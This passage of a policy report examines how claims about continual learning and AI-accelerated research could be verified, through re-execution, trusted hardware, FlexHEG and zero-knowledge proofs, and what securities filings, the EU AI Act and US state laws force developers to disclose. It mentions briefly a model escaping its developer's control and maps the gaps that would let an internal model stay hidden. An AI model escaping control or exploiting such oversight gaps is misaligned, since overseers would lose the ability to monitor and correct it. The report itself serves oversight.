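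FlexHEG is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security. Buyers would also need to know that the factory hadn't tampered with the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests closely inspecting about one in 1,000 finished devices. By the same formula as before, this would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. Inspecting devices would not address stockpiles of ordinary chips.

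### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. It relies on mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip or see any of the training data.

The matrix multiplications in training are much easier to check than to carry out. Suppose a developer claims that C is the product of A and B, which each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

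A(Br) = Cr

This takes only about 50 million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random tests to numbers that the developer has committed to but keeps hidden.

A developer needs a very long time to produce a proof of training, though a verifier can check it quickly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to a question, because a training run is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the overhead of earlier systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove individual training steps for image-recognition networks. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a LoRA update to a language model.

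| System | What it proves | Weights in largest model | Developer's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 1,100 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 803 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a short text | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus a one-off commitment | Under 0.5 seconds |

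zkLoRA is further from practical use than its 13 billion weights suggest. It takes 803 seconds per example, so proving a training run on 10,000 examples would take one chip about 93 days, and a frontier developer may train on millions. Kaizen proves a change to every weight, but its largest model is about 100,000 times smaller than one with a trillion weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving how well a model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't prepare the model for the test questions an auditor then chooses. It then proves how well the committed model answers them. The reported times are estimates, made by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data. If the method works as they expect, it would suit claims about continual learning quite well, because a developer could prove that an updated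 model beats the previous one on new material and does no worse on old skills, while keeping both sets of weights secret. The proof wouldn't show how the developer made the update.

### What is ready to use

| Approach | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Research prototypes, with up to 2 billion weights | Tests on frontier training runs |
| Trusted execution environments | On sale, mainly to protect data and models | Signed records that cover a whole frontier run |
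| FlexHEG | Proposal | Working, tamper-proof devices |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Research prototypes for small networks or single steps | Far lower cost |
| Power meters and network taps for checking AI work | Mostly proposals | Reliable ways to interpret the readings |

Re-execution seems the most promising method for a developer that wants to prove something soon. It adds modest overhead in the published tests, and the developer could hire a trusted auditor to rerun the segments instead of waiting for new hardware. Storage would be a burden at frontier scale. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes 12 bytes, including the optimiser's state, one checkpoint fills 12 terabytes and 1,000 fill 12 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by checking the run in stages and deleting the segments that the verifier didn't choose.

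### Why continual learning is a hard case

In ordinary pretraining, a developer can commit to its data and a random seed before training starts. The seed determines the order of the data, so the developer can't choose an order that helps it cheat. A model that learns from use has no complete dataset to shuffle in advance, so its developer can only commit to the data as they arrive. Each update to Cursor Tab, for example, changes which suggestions programmers see, and therefore the data the model learns from next.

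A verifier could still replay an update with the recorded data, but this wouldn't reveal whether the developer had left data out, such as every conversation in which a customer complained. To guard against this, the developer could give each customer a receipt containing a hash of the conversation. Customers could later check that their conversations were in the developer's Merkle tree, and an auditor could check that the developer followed its stated rules for discarding data. The developer could also invent customers, so the auditor would need to compare the record with billing data or contact a random sample of accounts.

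Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces part of its own training data. The verifier can regenerate the model's answers if the developer has saved the weights and random numbers used to produce them. It can't reproduce a customer's reaction or a web page that has since changed, so it has to accept the recorded version.

A certificate for one set of weights also stops applying when the weights change. At one new version every five hours, Composer would go through about 1,750 versions in a year. The training record can instead grow, with each version linked to the one before. If 1% of the 1,750 updates were false, an auditor who replayed 300 chosen at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one, though perhaps months after customers had used it.

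Test results don't carry forward in this way. Liu and colleagues, who developed in-cell learning, consider this "loss of certification" a bigger drawback of continual learning than the computing it requires. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) studies ways to retrain a network so that properties already proved are likely to still hold. Its examples include a network that recognises handwritten digits, which is far simpler than a chatbot. For a language model, the developer would have to rerun its safety and forgetting tests after every important update.

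### Which claims a proof could settle

A good proof could establish that a developer used reinforcement learning, because the verifier would run the code that turns rewards into weight changes. It could also show how much reinforcement learning the developer did. For example, 2,000 updates with 512 answers each make about a million training answers. Liu and Sharma's records can show that a particular piece of data was in the training run or, if the developer opens the full training data to the verifier, that it wasn't. This would help settle whether a company trained on a customer's conversations or on a benchmark's answers.

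All these findings apply only to the weights in the proof. To show that customers are using the same model, the developer would need to prove that the product's answers come from those weights. Liang and colleagues describe existing zero-knowledge systems that do this for individual answers, and trusted hardware could do it too.

Showing that a method caused a gain takes a second training run that differs only in the part under test, so a proof of one run isn't enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers two runs with the same random choices but different programs for checking answers. Any difference between the runs must come from the checker, because they would be identical if it had no influence on the training. A developer could apply this idea to customer feedback by starting two runs from the same checkpoint, giving one the real feedback and the other shuffled feedback,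 and proving that everything else was the same. The developer would need several such pairs to show that the result wasn't luck.

Proofs would help even less with claims that AI is speeding up research. The hash of a training program is the same whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it, and a perfect record of the run wouldn't show who had the idea or how long the work would have taken without AI.

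## What the law makes developers disclose

Developers can decline to produce technical proofs, but the law can compel some disclosures and penalize false statements. Anthropic's prospectus is the best recent example of a company describing its self-improvement under these legal constraints.

### Why a prospectus differs from an interview

Sholto Douglas risked little when he said on a podcast that continual learning would probably be solved in 2026. A company risks more when it makes a claim in a prospectus, the document it gives investors before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the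 banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

Interviews carry some legal risk too, because US law forbids securities fraud in any setting. But an investor who sues over a statement in an interview generally has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Officials also review a prospectus before the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, and Anthropic filed five confidential amendments before the public version. But the SEC doesn't audit the company's internal records or vouch for the final prospectus. It normally publishes its letters and the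 company's replies some weeks after the review ends, so outsiders may learn whether the staff questioned any of Anthropic's claims about AI.

Liability also depends on how a company words a claim. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A number in a prospectus therefore deserves more weight than a sentence that begins "we believe".

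### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a general warning from that version that using AI to speed up research may make the company's models advance faster than its safety work. Mowshowitz quotes a more specific statement from the 2 November amendment, that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of a dramatic speed-up caused by AI.

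Risk warnings protect the company that issues them. If Anthropic crosses its threshold, slows its research and loses value, it can cite the warning in its defense if sued. Companies list many remote risks because adding one costs very little, while leaving out a real one could cost billions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing has 335 pages in total, and quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, saying that sprawling lists are common.

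The November sentence is more informative than most of those pages because it refers to a particular definition and a short period. The word "may" also matters. In 2023, a US appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. If Anthropic had already concluded that it met its own definition, "may imminently" could mislead investors in the same way. The sentence is therefore fairly good evidence that the company had not reached that conclusion by 2 November. Anthropic could still have met the definition by then, and Cotra thinks it already had.

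### Anthropic's growth claims

Growth claims have the opposite purpose, which is to attract buyers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion from the public, plus $26 billion from business partners. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives the amended filing's main figures on AI-assisted work:

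| Anthropic's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | What counts as a contribution |
| Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in July–September 2026 as in 2024 | How useful the extra code is |
| Since April 2026, internal use of Claude has been worth more than the monthly payroll, at the prices customers pay | What that use costs Anthropic, and what it achieves |
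| The value of internal use rose more than 250-fold from January to September 2026 | How much more research got done |

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line or a whole set of changes, or explain how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that several of its operating figures come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The 90% figure also advertises Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

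The 45-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase Anthropic reported in its June essay for an earlier quarter, against an earlier baseline. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that rise into a roughly 2.4-fold increase in research output (the square root of 45/8). Research output probably didn't more than double in three months, so either the new code is less useful on average or Anthropic counted it differently.

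The 250-fold figure is about the same as doubling every month for eight months. It measures consumption, so an agent that runs all night and finds nothing adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method at the same price. Switching to a more expensive model also raises the total, even if the work stays the same. The comparison with payroll leaves out pay in shares.

Anthropic states its strongest claim about self-improvement as an opinion, writing that "we believe the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains", and that this continuously accelerates its development. To win a lawsuit over that sentence, an investor would have to show more than that progress later slowed. Anthropic presents this acceleration to investors as both a danger and a reason to buy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads this loop as the company's core business plan, and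 reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A prospectus has to explain how a company trains its models only if leaving that out would mislead investors. Anthropic lists the kinds of work Claude does, such as running experiments and producing training data, but the list doesn't show whether any model's weights keep changing after training. A filing can still include information about internal models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

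OpenAI has no comparable prospectus, and its chief executive has ruled out a listing this year, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). As a listed company, Anthropic must now file quarterly and annual reports. It doesn't have to keep publishing the share of code that Claude writes, so if the figure disappears, that won't necessarily mean it fell.

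### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act asks about training methods directly. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation on it (older models have until August 2027). Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include:

- the model's architecture and number of weights
- the training methods and techniques, with the main design choices and the reasons for them
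- where the training data came from and how the company selected them
- the computing power used for training.

If a company taught a model through nightly low-rank updates based on users' corrections, those updates would belong under training methods.

The company keeps this documentation and hands it over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91). If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself and may ask for access to source code (Article 92). A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, whose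 revenue was about $35 billion over the 12 months to September, 3% would be about $1 billion.

Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public sees much less. Developers have to publish a summary of each model's training content. On the Commission's template, they state whether they used data from users' interactions and whether they used AI-generated data. A developer that keeps training a released model on new data is expected to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is important. Nothing else in these laws comes closer to making developers tell the public that a model learns from use. But a developer would answer "yes" on user data whether it used the data in a single ordinary training run or in a thousand small updates. The answers on quantity are also vague, since the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which Anthropic reports for Claude Opus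 5.

The Act's biggest gap concerns models that a company keeps to itself. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, says the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether that covers a model that does a quarter of the research for the next product. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations, or after the developer knows that it will. The notice can alert officials to a large model, but the developer doesn't have to explain in it how the model learns.

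### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models, but its disclosure rules concern danger rather than training methods. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

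This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The cause could be, for instance, a model escaping its developer's control. A company that believed its continually learning assistant posed no catastrophic risk could leave the learning method out of its summary.

SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. This rule fits occasional releases better than continual learning. If a company made five small updates a day, each might be too minor to trigger a report, even if together they changed the model a great deal over a year.

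The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer's risk report therefore now carries some of the legal liability that a prospectus does. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

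New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it can't yet have produced any evidence. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can ask for the records behind a company's summary, but how much an audit reveals about training depends on its scope. Checking whether a company followed its safety framework might require only the minutes of a risk assessment, while checking whether an internal model's weights change every night would require training logs or access to the model.

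The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that refuses to show its auditor an internal model breaks a promise but not the law. The federal government also keeps some of its own work on AI testing secret. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that when a campaign group sued for the records, the White House withheld its seven-page testing framework and the full list of companies giving it early access.

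### Employees and leaked documents

Employees can reveal things that no law requires a company to publish. SB 53 protects them only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who builds a new learning method may not hold one of the protected jobs, and a method's secrecy alone isn't grounds for a report. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

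Securities law covers more people. Any employee who knows that a figure in a prospectus is false can report it to the SEC, which pays rewards in some successful cases. If Claude had written only 60% of Anthropic's code in September, hundreds of engineers might have known. That makes an outright lie about the 90% figure unlikely, though it does little to prevent a generous definition of "contribution".

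Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows what a public witness can and can't establish. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher, accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" as he left, and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. According to NDTV, he left before his shares vested, so he apparently gave up money to speak, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. His job also gave him a closer view of the company than outsiders have.

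But Coxon's warning was mainly a judgement about the future, and he could be sincere and still be wrong. Outsiders can't tell from his resignation whether Anthropic has a model that learns continually. His colleague's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who work together share information and arguments. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even if only one in a thousand were this alarmed, there would be about five. Employees who stay and sound confident need the same scrutiny, since many own shares that would lose value if they said otherwise.

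A statement such as "the assistant on our internal chat has updated its weights every night since August" would be much stronger evidence of a method than a warning about extinction, because the witness could have seen it happen, other staff could confirm or deny it, and an investigator could look for the saved weights. The statement would be much weaker evidence if the witness worked on another team and had only heard about it from someone else.

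Leaked documents are useful because somebody wrote them before the dispute began, often for colleagues who would have noticed mistakes. Part of Anthropic's prospectus leaked before it was public. The Wall Street Journal, which saw a draft, reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, and the public filing gave $80.7 billion. Reuters had also published details that the filing later confirmed. Reports of the company's valuation were less accurate, because they described what investors were expected to pay rather than facts Anthropic already knew. They put its value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but the top of the price range in November implied about $1.02 trillion. Similarly, a leaked plan for continual learning would show that a company intended to try it, but leaked test results would be needed to show that it worked.

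### What could stay secret

Suppose a developer has an internal assistant that it does not plan to release, and the assistant's weights change every night as it learns from staff. The table shows who would find out about this.

| Source of disclosure | What a regulator would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| US securities filings | The method's existence, if omitting it would mislead investors | The same, probably in general terms |
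| EU AI Act, before release | Probably nothing about the method | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, after release in Europe | The training method, on request | Whether the developer trained on user data or AI-generated data |
| California's SB 53 | The method, if the company's summary of catastrophic risks describes it | Only the general approach to internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
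| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on what the auditor publishes |
| White House accord | Nothing by right | Nothing by right |
| An employee | The method, if the employee reports it | The method, if the employee takes the risk of going public |

A developer could therefore obey all these laws and keep the assistant secret from the public as long as it stayed inside the company. Regulators would be more likely to learn about it, but mostly if they already knew what to ask. California could narrow the gap by asking developers to state, in the summaries it already receives, whether internal use changes any model's weights.
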